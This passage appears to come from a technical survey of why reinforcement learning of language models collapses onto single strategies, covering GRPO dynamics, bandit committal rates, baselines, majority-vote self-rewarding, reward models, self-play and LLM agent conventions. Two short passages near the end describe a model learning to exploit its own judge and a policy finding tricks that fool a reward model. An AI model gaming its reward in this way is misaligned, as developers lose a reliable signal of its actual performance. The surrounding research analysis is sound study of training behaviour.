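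Other remedies act on the reward or the update. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for uneven use of correct answers. In their experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the penalty raised the chance of solving a problem from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points. It also raised the diversity of equations in correct answers by up to 45 per cent. On ModeBench, however, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that replaying stored strategies did better on average than this method and the other alternatives they tried.

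### When strategies share one network

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) defines strategies by how training on one answer affects another. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the direction to move the network's parameters to make that answer more likely. The overlap K_ij between the gradients of answers i and j measures how much reinforcing j also reinforces i. Two answers belong to the same strategy if reinforcing one makes the other more likely and both have nearly the same overlaps with the other sampled answers. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups corresponded well to solution methods labelled by another language model.

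With this definition, Huang and colleagues derived a common equation for GRPO and two related methods, DAPO and GSPO. The expected change in the probability of answer i is

η π_i Σ_j π_j K_ij A_j c_j,

where η is the step size, π_i the answer's current probability and A_j the advantage of answer j over its group. The correction c_j is 1 for GRPO and depends on answer length for the other two. Averaging the sum over all training problems gives the fitness f_i of answer i. Within a strategy, an answer's share q_i then changes by

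η q_i (f_i − f̄)

plus noise, where f̄ is the strategy's average fitness. This is the replicator equation with fitness in place of reward. The total probability of a strategy also grows or shrinks at a rate set by its average fitness.

A strategy's fitness can differ from its reward because one network handles every problem. A general method such as brute calculation benefits from training on many problems, while an equally correct but specialised method may lose probability because little of the other training supports it. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one strategy will very likely end up with nearly all the probability. Their proof relies on different strategies almost always having different fitness. Collapse happens differently in Sinha and colleagues' work, where one of two equal competitors wins because it started ahead.

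The proof also assumes small steps and treats the overlaps between answers as constant while the strategies compete, so experiments are a better guide to whether collapse happens in practice. Huang and colleagues trained two Qwen models and a Phi model, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming problems. With several standard methods, accuracy rose for a while and then suddenly fell. Before the drop, the updates from different answers had begun to point in more similar directions. This suggests a loss of diversity, but less directly than the strategy counts from ModeBench do. On a science test with four answer choices per question, concentration did not cause the same loss of accuracy.

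The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, has another model suggest four solution methods for each training problem and adds a penalty that stops any method from growing much faster than the others. On the 2026 AIME, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.7 per cent with Mesh Learning and 43.3 per cent with GRPO. With the suggested methods but no penalty, it also scored 43.3 per cent. The AIME has only 30 questions, so the improvement is about four more correct answers, but Mesh Learning also did better on all four main tests for both Qwen models.

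### What the simple equations leave out

The softmax example gives each strategy its own score, so reinforcing A affects B only by taking probability from it. In a neural network, reinforcing A may also raise B's score. Huang and colleagues' equations include this effect, but the simpler models of Sinha and colleagues and of d'Aliberti and colleagues do not.

The simple models also omit *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability beyond a set limit in one update. Huang and colleagues treat a clipped answer as contributing nothing and assume steps much smaller than the limit. Clipping can slow a leading strategy's growth, but it does not by itself restore a strategy that the model has stopped producing.

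A larger omission is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which many training recipes include. Suppose training maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The best policy then gives each option a probability proportional to

p_i(0) · e^(r_i/β),

where p_i(0) is its starting probability. If A and B earn exactly the same reward, their ratio at the optimum is still 3 to 2, however small β is. The penalty thus counteracts winner-take-all growth between exact equals, although a weak penalty may take a long time to do so.

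It gives much less protection when strategies differ in fitness. If A's effective reward exceeds B's by 0.05 and β is 0.01, the formula multiplies the ratio of A to B by e^5, or about 148. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a large enough gap relative to β puts nearly all the probability on one strategy.

Results with the penalty are mixed. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried several strengths on their smallest model. On the ingredient-choosing task, where the starting model was already diverse, the strongest penalty kept diversity at 0.93 and gave an 83 per cent chance of success in eight attempts. Replay kept diversity at only 0.56, with a similar success rate. On the algebra problems, the same penalty cut the success rate to 21 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for replay. A penalty can preserve only the variety the starting model has, and it may also preserve that model's mistakes.

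### Do different runs choose the same winner?

Collapse makes training less repeatable only if different runs collapse onto different strategies. Under the ordinary gradient without noise, the correct strategy with the highest starting probability always wins. Since runs of one recipe usually start from the same pretrained model, they would all collapse onto the correct strategy that pretraining made most likely. But under Cross's rule with a finite step, strategy B in the example would win in 40 per cent of runs.

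Lochab and colleagues' toy model of GRPO fell in between, since chance determined the winner only among answers that started equal. Fitness depends partly on the pretrained network and the training problems, which all runs share, so differences in fitness may make runs more alike. But fitness also depends on which answers the model currently gives, so a chance event early in training could still change which strategy is fittest.

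The diversity scores from language models cannot settle the question, because two runs can both score zero after settling on different strategies. The Python problems in ModeBench offer a clue. Two runs of one recipe ended with very different chances of a correct answer in eight attempts, 17 per cent and 100 per cent. d'Aliberti and colleagues also report sixteen runs from a search over training settings, which all ended at about 17 per cent, as did two further runs with the original settings. Such similar scores suggest that nearly all the runs settled into the same habit and one escaped to a better one, although the scores alone do not prove it. (A learner can also get stuck on a worse option because it rarely tries the better one.)

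In commercial models, the winning strategies can differ between developers. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave seven models the same problems and compared eight answers from one model with eight split evenly between two. For all 21 pairs, the mixed set contained more distinct correct strategies than the two models produced alone, on average. But these models differ in pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so pretraining may have determined which strategies won.

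A language model is trained on thousands of problems, and on some of them the leading strategies are likely to start close enough together that chance decides which one wins. Two runs could therefore settle on the same strategies for most problems but different ones for the rest.

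## Getting stuck by trying too little

When several strategies earn the same reward, an agent can settle on any of them without losing reward. But it can also settle on an action that earns less than another, even when the reward never changes and only one action is best. It stays there only because it seldom tries the better action, so it seldom gets the reward that would make it try that action more.

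### A learner that never tries the better arm

The simplest setting is a *bandit*, a problem in which the same decision repeats. Its options are called arms. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies a bandit with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, the log-odds of choosing the better arm, so it chooses that arm with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

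Their learner uses a sampled version of the natural gradient. It also subtracts a *baseline* b from each reward, so that a reward above b counts as a success and a reward below b as a failure. With step size α, the updates are:

- after the better arm, θ changes by α(1 − b)/p
- after the worse arm, θ changes by αb/(1 − p)

Weighting each change by its probability gives α(1 − b) + αb = α, so θ rises by α on average at every step, whatever the baseline.

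Individual runs, however, can get stuck on the worse arm. If the baseline b is −1, even a reward of 0 counts as a success, so choosing the worse arm makes the learner more likely to choose it again. This is called a *committal update*. Chung and colleagues proved that with any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, there is a positive probability that from some point on the learner never chooses the better arm.

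The proof multiplies the chances of missing the better arm at each step. Take a simplified case in which θ starts at 0 and falls by 1 with each pull of the worse arm. The chance of missing the better arm is 0.50 on the first pull, 0.73 on the second and 0.88 on the third. The chance of missing it forever is

0.50 × 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × … ≈ 0.30.

The product stays above zero because the factors approach 1 so quickly. The true update makes each fall slightly larger than α|b|, because it divides by 1 − p. With α = 1 and b = −1, the product is about 0.41. If the better arm starts ahead, an early streak of bad pulls can still bring θ below zero, after which the same argument applies.

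Chung and colleagues also ran the learner 100 times at each of three step sizes, with b = −1 and 200 steps per run. Runs with the same step size differed only by chance. The learner settled on the worse arm in 5 per cent of runs at the smallest step size, 14 per cent at the middle one and 22 per cent at the largest.

### The committal rate

A learner can get stuck on the worse arm if its chance of picking the better arm falls too fast. Suppose it keeps picking the worse arm, and the chance of picking the better one falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on. The probability of missing the better arm n times in a row is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1), which equals 1/(n + 1) and goes to zero. If the chance instead falls from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, the probability of never picking the better arm is 1/2.

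Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this boundary into a test. Imagine that the learner draws action a at every step, and let π_t(a) be the probability it gives that action after t steps. The *committal rate* of the algorithm on a is the largest power κ for which 1 − π_t(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ. Formally,

κ(a) = sup { k ≥ 0 : lim sup t^k · [1 − π_t(a)] < ∞ }.

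They prove that an algorithm that learns from its own samples is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse action. The theorem assumes positive rewards without noise.

The ordinary softmax gradient passes this test. When the learner draws action a, the update raises that action's score by an amount proportional to 1 − π(a), so the steps shrink as the policy nears certainty. With two actions, write u for the other action's probability, η for the step size and r for the reward. Each draw of a lowers u by about 2ηr·u², so after t draws u is roughly 1/(2ηrt), which gives a committal rate of exactly 1. Under the natural gradient without a baseline, each draw raises the log-odds of a by at least ηr, however high they already are. The other action's probability therefore falls exponentially, so the committal rate is infinite and the learner can fail.

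An algorithm can pass the test and still fail. For example, one that never updates has a committal rate of 0 but learns nothing. Caution can also limit how fast an algorithm learns. Suppose an algorithm commits to the best action and to some worse action at the same rate. Mei and colleagues prove that if it is certain to reach the best action, it has no chance of settling faster than 1/t.

They use this trade-off to explain why engineers need to try several seeds. Popular methods such as PPO grew out of the natural gradient, so on this account they are fast but sometimes fail. It then makes sense to run several copies and keep the best. If each run had a 22 per cent chance of failing, five independent runs would all fail only about once in 2,000 attempts. But keeping the best run works only when failed runs earn visibly less reward, so it doesn't help engineers choose between runs that score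 equally well but have learned different values.

### How the baseline changes where runs end

In the two-armed bandit, any baseline between 0 and 1 removes the danger of getting stuck, because pulling the worse arm then counts as a failure. Researchers usually choose baselines to reduce the variance of the updates, but Chung and colleagues showed that variance does not explain this effect. They used a bandit with three arms, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started the learner with only a 0.6 per cent chance of choosing the best arm. They then compared two baselines that give the same variance, one 0.5 above the value that minimises variance and one 0.5 below it. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm, while some with the lower baseline settled on the arm with a reward of 0.7.

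Even the minimum-variance baseline left some runs stuck. It can fall below 0.7, the second-best arm's reward, and then each pull of that arm makes another pull more likely. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 raises the best arm's probability whichever arm the learner draws, but choosing one requires knowing the rewards in advance. If the baseline is higher than every reward, each action becomes less likely after the learner tries it, so the policy keeps changing without settling.

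A practical baseline is the policy's own average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with this baseline the natural gradient reaches the best action with probability 1, provided the step size adapts suitably when rewards are noisy. As the policy concentrates on one action, the average approaches that action's reward, so the updates that favour the action further shrink towards zero. This lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1. The result weakens the 2021 explanation of why seeds matter, since PPO normally uses an estimate of average reward as its baseline.

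A guarantee that a policy will eventually find the best action may not help much in practice. In one simulation from the 2023 paper, the best of 20 actions had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second best about 0.95, and both rewards were very noisy. The policy began with an 88 per cent chance of choosing the second best action, and it took about 8 million steps to move to the best. A developer who stopped after a million steps would have seen a run that looked permanently stuck.

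GRPO's batch average has a similar effect. If every answer in a batch earns the same low reward, the mistakes become neither more nor less likely, and the model doesn't improve until it samples a better answer.

Similar effects appear when a task takes many steps. Chung and colleagues trained agents with the natural gradient in a maze of four rooms, where the best goal was in the furthest room. With a baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance value, the agents settled on behaviour that reached no goal within the time limit. The effect appeared less consistently with the ordinary gradient, and in one experiment the higher baselines reduced performance.

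### Later results on the ordinary gradient

Theorists have since shown that the ordinary softmax gradient is more robust than they had expected. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gave the first proof that it reaches the best arm with a constant step size, though only a small one. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the result to any constant step size, as long as no two arms have the same average reward.

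The later proof's main argument is by contradiction. If the learner draws only one arm from some point on, the probabilities of the other arms must add up to a finite total over all future steps, or the learner would draw one of them again. Each increase in the chosen arm's score is proportional to the combined probability of the others, so that score can rise only by a finite amount. The chosen arm's probability therefore cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. This leaves the other arms with some minimum probability, so the learner must draw them again, which contradicts the assumption. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves a similar result for policies in which actions share parameters, under conditions on the features that describe the actions. This is a step towards a result for neural networks, but still far from one.

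These theorems concern what happens eventually. Researchers measure performance along the way by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. With two arms, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, found a sharp threshold for the step size. The threshold scales with the gap between the arms' average rewards. Regret grows only with the logarithm of time when the step size is below the threshold, but can grow as a power of time when it is above.

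With more arms, the step size may need to be much smaller. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) considers two good arms that differ by a small gap Δ and many bad ones. Training quickly makes the bad arms less likely, which frees probability for the two good ones. Unless the step size is of order Δ² or smaller (Δ² is 0.0001 for a gap of 0.01), chance effectively picks one of the good arms, and that arm has nearly all the probability by the time the bad arms are negligible. If it is the slightly worse arm, the better one may take an extremely long time to recover.

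Lattimore's proof uses a continuous-time approximation and requires the number of arms to grow with the logarithm of the training time, but his simulations of the step-by-step algorithm show the same behaviour. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves that in the same continuous-time model, the policy still converges to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant step size. Both results can hold because Lattimore's concerns the loss over a fixed, long period, and the policy may converge after that period ends.

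Lattimore's case is the most worrying of these for repeatability, because two runs can settle on different actions whose rewards are so close that a developer would hardly notice the difference in the training scores. The accident that separates the runs also happens early. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) suggests increasing the learning rate over time, since larger steps become safe once the best action has built up a lead.

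### Erev and Roth's rule

Economists found the same boundary in a different way. In the 1990s, Ido Erev and Alvin Roth used a simple learning rule to explain how people play games in experiments. The learner keeps a positive number, called a propensity, for each action. It chooses each action with probability proportional to its propensity, then adds the reward it receives to that action's propensity. All rewards must be positive.

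This is like an urn in which better colours gain more balls per draw. Every reward adds to a growing total, so each new one changes the probabilities less. Suppose two actions start with propensities of 1, and the worse one pays 1. After the learner has chosen the worse action n times in a row, the better action's probability is 1/(n + 2). The probability of such a streak is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero as n grows, so the learner is certain to try the better action eventually.

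Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when one learner faces a fixed problem and all propensities start positive, the rule has zero probability of converging to a worse action. They credit the economist Alan Beggs with an earlier proof of this case. In games, the rule likewise has zero probability of converging to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, but different runs can still lock in different equilibria.

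A small change to the rule removes the guarantee. W. Brian Arthur's version rescales the propensities after every step so that they add up to Cn after n steps. If the learner keeps choosing an action with a payoff of 1, the probability of any other action falls like 1/n^(1/C). With C = 1/2, it falls like 1/n², fast enough that the learner may never try a better action. Hopkins and Posch describe a game in which one option always gives each player 2 and the other always gives 1. When C is below 1, a player using Arthur's version can still end up choosing the option that gives 1.

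The same calculation applies to Cross's rule. With a fixed step size, a streak of rewarded choices of one action makes the probabilities of the others shrink exponentially. A run can therefore get stuck on a worse action, even though the replicator equation always leads from a mixed policy to the best one.

| Learning rule | Better action's probability after n draws of a worse one | Can it miss the better action forever? |
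|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, negative baseline | Falls exponentially | Yes |
| Natural gradient, average reward as baseline | Falls no faster than 1/n | No |
| Ordinary softmax gradient | Falls like 1/n | No |
| Cross's rule, fixed step size | Falls exponentially | Yes |
| Erev and Roth's rule | Falls like 1/n | No |
| Arthur's version, worse action pays 1 | Falls like 1/n^(1/C) | Yes, if C is below 1 |

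Whether a run can recover from bad luck therefore depends on how the size of an update changes as the policy nears certainty, and on whether the baseline makes a poor result count as a success. Neither can be determined from the average update. Recovery also depends on where the data comes from. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient reaches the best action with any bounded baseline if a separate rule chooses the actions and gives each one a large enough minimum probability, and if the updates correct for the difference between that rule and the policy. The minimum can shrink over time, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√t.

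All of these rules keep every action's probability above zero. *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (Nicole, Sollich and Galla, 2016) instead models a learner that holds a finite number of copies of each idea and replaces unsuccessful copies with successful ones. If chance removes the last copy of an idea, the learner can't recover it.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

A mistaken belief can survive because nobody tests it. This can happen in a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a term the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. In such an equilibrium, all players do what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything the players observe, but they may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. For example, a manager who thinks an assistant would botch the accounts, and so always does them alone, never sees evidence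 to the contrary.

A single learner can get stuck in the same way. Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, while arm B pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The learner tries each arm once and then always chooses the one with the higher average so far, preferring B in a tie. In 20 per cent of runs, B pays nothing on its first try. Its average is then 0 and stays there, because the learner never chooses B again. In another 5 per cent, B pays on its first try, but its average later falls below 0.5 and the learner abandons it. So in a quarter of all runs, the learner ends up choosing A forever, with an accurate estimate of A and a badly wrong one of B. A policy-gradient learner may hold no explicit estimate of B's reward, but a very low probability of choosing B has much the same effect.

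More exploration would fix this learner's problem, since a few extra tries of B would usually correct its average for B. It would not help the two hunters who both hunt hare, because one who tried stag alone would only confirm that hare was the better choice.

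## When training one model is a coordination game

Unlike the two hunters, a model that trains alone has no other player to respond to. One could therefore object that *equilibrium selection*, the study of which equilibrium a process reaches when there are several, doesn't apply to it. On this view, which answer is best doesn't depend on what the model currently does, and a run that misses the best answer explored too little.

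The objection is correct when the reward is fixed. "Always answer A" and "always answer B" cannot then both be strict equilibria, because the first requires A to earn more than B and the second requires the reverse. Compilers and proof checkers provide fixed rewards. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) points out that these tools' results do not depend on the model's internal state.

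The objection fails when an answer earns more because the model already gives it often. Answer A can then earn more than B in a model that nearly always answers A, but less than B in a model that nearly always answers B. In effect, the model's current policy is the other player in a coordination game. If rare answers earn more than common ones, training instead tends towards a mixture of answers.

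### Rewards for agreeing with oneself

Some training methods need no answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers a question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. A slightly simpler reward is the probability that a second, independent answer would match the first. An answer with share p_i then earns p_i on average, and the policy's average reward is S, the sum of the squared shares. Under the natural policy gradient, the replicator equation becomes

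dp_i/dt = p_i (p_i − S).

The same equation describes a pure coordination game, in which two players each get 1 if they choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Always giving the same answer is a strict equilibrium, whichever answer it is, because any other answer would match nothing and get 0.

Suppose a model gives one answer 55 per cent of the time and another 45 per cent. Then S = 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. The first answer's share grows at a rate of 0.55 × (0.55 − 0.505), or about 0.025, and the second shrinks at the same rate. With only two answers the equation simplifies to dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which has an exact solution:

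| Training time (steps × step size) | Share of the first answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 1.4 | 60% |
| 3.5 | 75% |
| 5.2 | 90% |
| 7.8 | 99% |

The equation does not depend on which answer is correct. If the second answer is correct, accuracy on this question falls from 45 per cent towards zero while the reward rises from 0.505 towards 1. A model that instead starts with a 45 per cent chance of giving the first answer and a 55 per cent chance of giving the second ends up always giving the second. The boundary between the two outcomes is at 50 per cent.

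With more than two answers, the log of the ratio p_i/p_j grows at the rate p_i − p_j, so the order of the answers never changes and the initial leader wins. The second-place answer may still gain for a while. If the shares are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, S is 0.345, which is just below the second answer's share, so that share grows slightly until the leader's growth pushes S above it.

Majority voting has a similar effect. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) shows that with two possible answers and three samples, the more common answer's expected reward exceeds the other's by 2p − 1, where p is the more common answer's probability, exactly as in the simpler version. If p is 55 per cent, the gap is 0.10, and with nine samples it would be about 0.22. But individual votes are noisy. The 45 per cent answer wins 43 per cent of three-sample votes, so a few such wins early in training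 could carry one run across the boundary but not another.

He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its share, the policy converges to always giving that answer. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. The reward was the average log-probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which also favours answers that are already common. On 22 of the problems, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong. This is good evidence that the starting preference matters, but it does not measure how often two runs on the same problem reach different answers.

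### Many questions in one network

Questions that share a network also influence one another. Ding studied this in a model with N two-answer questions. Each question depends on its own parameter and on one shared by all the questions, such as a general bias towards answering "yes". Initially, half the questions lean towards one answer and half towards the other.

Each question's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets signal from every question. Adding questions therefore slows the rate at which the model makes up its mind about each one, which leaves more time for a small shared bias to grow. With three samples per question, the bias grows as long as the leading answers have shares below about 79 per cent. Once the model is surer than that, the bias shrinks. The number of questions above which the bias takes over is roughly

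N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² G),

where δ is the size of the initial chance bias, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each question, and G is larger when the model starts out less sure. Above this number, the model ends up giving the same answer to every question.

In one set of simulations, the threshold was about 536 questions. Ding ran several seeds with 584 questions and identical settings. Some runs collapsed onto a single answer and others did not. Within about the first 100 passes through the questions, sampling noise had determined which runs would collapse, and later training did not change the result. This is what we would expect from the four-premise argument, although the model is simplified.

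Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Collapse became more likely as the number of training problems grew. A version of the network with no shared direction never collapsed, but collapse returned when a shared direction was added back. Forecasts based on the network before training correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse only 71 per cent of the time, partly because the links between questions changed during training.

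He and colleagues found a similar effect of dataset size in a language model. Majority-vote training never collapsed in three seeds with 32 training problems, and it always collapsed with 512. Chance made no visible difference at either size, as one would expect far from a threshold. They attribute the effect to small datasets causing only local changes to the model, whereas Ding attributes it to the shared bias.

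Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself is the clearest example of a coordination game among this section's cases where training changes a single model's weights. The game follows mathematically from the reward, and language models tend to move towards the initial majority, as expected. The evidence that chance alone sends runs to different equilibria comes mainly from simulations.

### Exploration as a guard against collapse

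Developers can counter the pull of the majority by adding exploration. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* analyses a term that draws the policy towards giving all n answers equally often:

dp_i/dt = p_i (p_i − S) + c (1/n − p_i).

The coefficient c sets the strength of exploration. For three or more answers, there are three regimes:

- If c is below 1/n, the only stable states have one dominant answer.
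- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), the only stable state is an even spread.
- Between these thresholds, both kinds of state are stable, and the starting point decides which one the model reaches.

With ten answers, the thresholds are 0.10 and about 0.28. Take c = 0.2, and suppose that one answer leads and the other nine have equal shares. The leader's share, M, stays constant when (10/9) × M(1 − M) = 0.2, which gives M = 0.235 or M = 0.765. If the leader starts above 23.5 per cent, its share settles at 76.5 per cent. If it starts below 23.5 per cent, its lead disappears. Preventing collapse therefore takes less exploration early on, before any answer has a large lead, than it does later.

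Repeatability is mainly a concern in the middle regime. In experiments with a small network and a language model, outcomes there depended on the starting point, the random seed, the learning rate and the optimiser. Above the upper threshold, no run stayed collapsed.

The same amount of exploration can have different effects depending on where it enters the training algorithm, which the analysis calls the path of the reward. GRPO usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. Suppose seven of eight answers agree, and a majority vote gives each of them a reward of 1 and the odd one 0. A bonus for rare answers, equal to c times the negative log of an answer's share of the group, gives the odd answer c × log 7 more than each majority answer. The odd answer then earns the higher total reward if c is above 1/log 7, or about 0.51.

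This holds if GRPO divides the sum of the vote reward and the bonus by its standard deviation. If it divides only the vote reward by its standard deviation, which is 0.33, the gap between the majority and the odd answer grows from 1 to about 3. The bonus then needs a coefficient of about 1.55 to stop an almost-collapsed model from collapsing further, or about 1.4 if the model still gives varied answers.

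*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, using 128 problems chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without exploration, the model collapsed onto one answer for 66 to 79 per cent of the problems on which it had not already settled, across six seeds. With a coefficient of 0.6 and the bonus inside the division, that share was at most 2 per cent in all six seeds. With the same coefficient but the bonus outside the division, it was 62 to 77 per cent in five seeds.

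The bonus prevented collapse but lowered the chance that a single answer was correct from 48.1 to 36.5 per cent. It raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts from 56 to 71 per cent. The paper proves, for a single question in isolation, that exploration that treats all answers alike also preserves their order of probability. Such exploration can stop a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it cannot make that answer the majority.

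Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried a different remedy, EVOL-RL, in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. Every majority answer still earns a higher reward than every minority answer, but within each group, answers with more unusual reasoning earn more. The method also rewards varied word choices and allows larger updates in favour of rare, successful answers.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME problems without an answer key and tested it on the 2025 problems:

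| | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| After majority-vote training (TTRL) | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| After EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |

In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one minority answer was right when the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105, this rate fell from 45.1 to 38.3 per cent under TTRL but rose from 45.3 to 55.5 per cent under EVOL-RL. Removing the reward for unusual reasoning lowered the trained model's chance of solving a 2024 AIME problem within 16 attempts from 43.2 to 27.0 per cent.

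Unlike the bonus for rare answers, EVOL-RL usually improved accuracy on single attempts as well. This is consistent with the proof about the order of answers, because EVOL-RL uses the reasoning as well as the final answer, and what the model learns from one question can change its answers to another. The scores are averages over 32 answers per problem, not over repeated training runs, so they provide little evidence about whether EVOL-RL makes runs more alike.

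### Judges that change with the model

A model can also judge its own answers one at a time, without a vote. He and colleagues tried this on a puzzle in which the model had to write an arithmetic expression with a given result. A second prompt then had the model judge whether its expression was correct. Around step 200 the judgements became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them, but they later recovered, and the share of truly correct answers kept rising. A version of the model that could already follow instructions improved from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

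The puzzle experiment shows little sign of a coordination game. Arithmetic is easy to check, so a competent judge gives nearly the same verdict whatever the model usually writes. A coordination game is more plausible for essays or advice, where a model might favour the style it already uses. Training would then strengthen both the style and the preference for it. This is a hypothesis that the puzzle experiment does not test.

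Many developers instead use a *reward model*, a separate network that learns to predict which outputs people prefer. If they retrain it on the policy's latest outputs, most of its data comes from the policy's common behaviours. Suppose two behaviours are equally good, with a true score of 1, and a cautious reward model subtracts 1/√m from the score of a behaviour with m examples in its data. A behaviour with 100 examples scores 0.9, and one with 25 scores 0.8. Training then favours the more common behaviour, which becomes more common still and supplies even more of the next round's data.

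Retraining the reward model can also lower the reward for common behaviour. If a policy has found a trick that fools the reward model, the trick will appear often in the new data, and people can mark it down. Whether retraining creates a coordination game therefore depends on whether the extra data mainly makes the reward model more confident or mainly exposes its mistakes. If people's judgements stay the same and the data covers both behaviours well, the reward model approaches a fixed reward function.

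### Self-play against copies

In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself, so the reward for a behaviour depends directly on how common it is among the copies. If the copies play the stag hunt, the model faces the same two basins as the hunters. The coordination structure is exact in such cases because it is part of the game's rules.

Most famous uses of self-play involve games that one side wins and the other loses, such as chess and Go. These are not coordination games, because a symmetric game in which one player's gain is the other's loss can have at most one strict equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. Two copies that play the same strategy get 0 on average. If "always play A" is a strict equilibrium, any other strategy B must get less than 0 against A, so A gets more than 0 against B. A player facing B would then do better by switching to A, so "always play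 B" is not an equilibrium. Self-play in these games can still cycle or get stuck for other reasons.

R-Zero, a system for training language models, combines self-play with majority voting. One model writes problems, and another learns to solve them by taking a majority vote among its own answers. The first model is rewarded most when the solver is about 50 per cent confident. For a question with two likely answers, that is the boundary between the basins. R-Zero may therefore keep selecting the questions on which chance matters most, although nobody appears to have tested whether repeated runs settle on different answers as a result.

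### Conventions among language model agents

Language models that interact with one another can form conventions without being retrained. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with the *naming game*. In each interaction, two agents from a group of 24 each chose a name from a list of ten letters. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but its instructions did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models, the whole group agreed on one name by the 15th round.

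Agents settled on some names more often than others, even when their models had shown no detectable preference on the first choice. A slight asymmetry in how agents responded to past successes and failures was enough to favour one name as the interactions continued.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, then studied how often repeated runs reached the same convention. Models chose between two words instead of ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded the probability that a model would choose each word after every possible recent history, and drew choices from those probabilities. They checked that this closely reproduced the behaviour of live models.

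For one pair of words and agents based on GPT-4o, the favoured word won 62.6 per cent of runs in the smallest of four group sizes, and 72.0, 98.1 and 100 per cent as the groups grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few chance matches early on could lead a small group to settle on either word, but their effects averaged out in large groups.

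Flint and colleagues' equations for very large groups show that the losing word is sometimes a stable convention too. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that large groups that start from the same conditions never reach it. They start inside the favoured word's basin. Larger batches may likewise average out chance differences between training runs, unless the model starts close to a boundary between basins.

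Conformity can create two stable states without any reward. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) placed 50 agents in a group, showed one agent at a time what all the others thought about an issue, and asked which of two positions it supported. On one contested issue, groups of Gemma 3 agents that started evenly split always moved to the same position. When 70 per cent of agents started with the opposite position, some groups kept it and others abandoned it. When 90 per cent did, nearly all groups kept it.

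For the same issue, De Marzo and colleagues temporarily added 35 agents with a fixed position. The group adopted that position and kept it after those agents were removed. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, however, the group always returned to supporting renewables. For this model, more than 60 per cent of about 100 pairs of positions had two stable outcomes.

The naming game is a coordination game by design, and the opinion experiments have similar basins without explicit payoffs. But neither changes the models' weights. The convention exists only in the agents' memory or surroundings, so these experiments are an analogy for how training might lock in a habit in one model. The link would be direct if developers trained a model on the agents' conversations.

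## Risk dominance

A coordination game has several stable outcomes, so a list of its equilibria doesn't tell us where learning will end up. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to compare them. Take a symmetric game with options A and B, where one player's payoffs are:

| | The other plays A | The other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | a | b |
| Play B | c | d |

This is a coordination game if a > c and d > b. The equilibrium in which both play A is *payoff-dominant* if a > d, so that both players earn more there than when both play B. It is *risk-dominant* if

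a − c > d − b.

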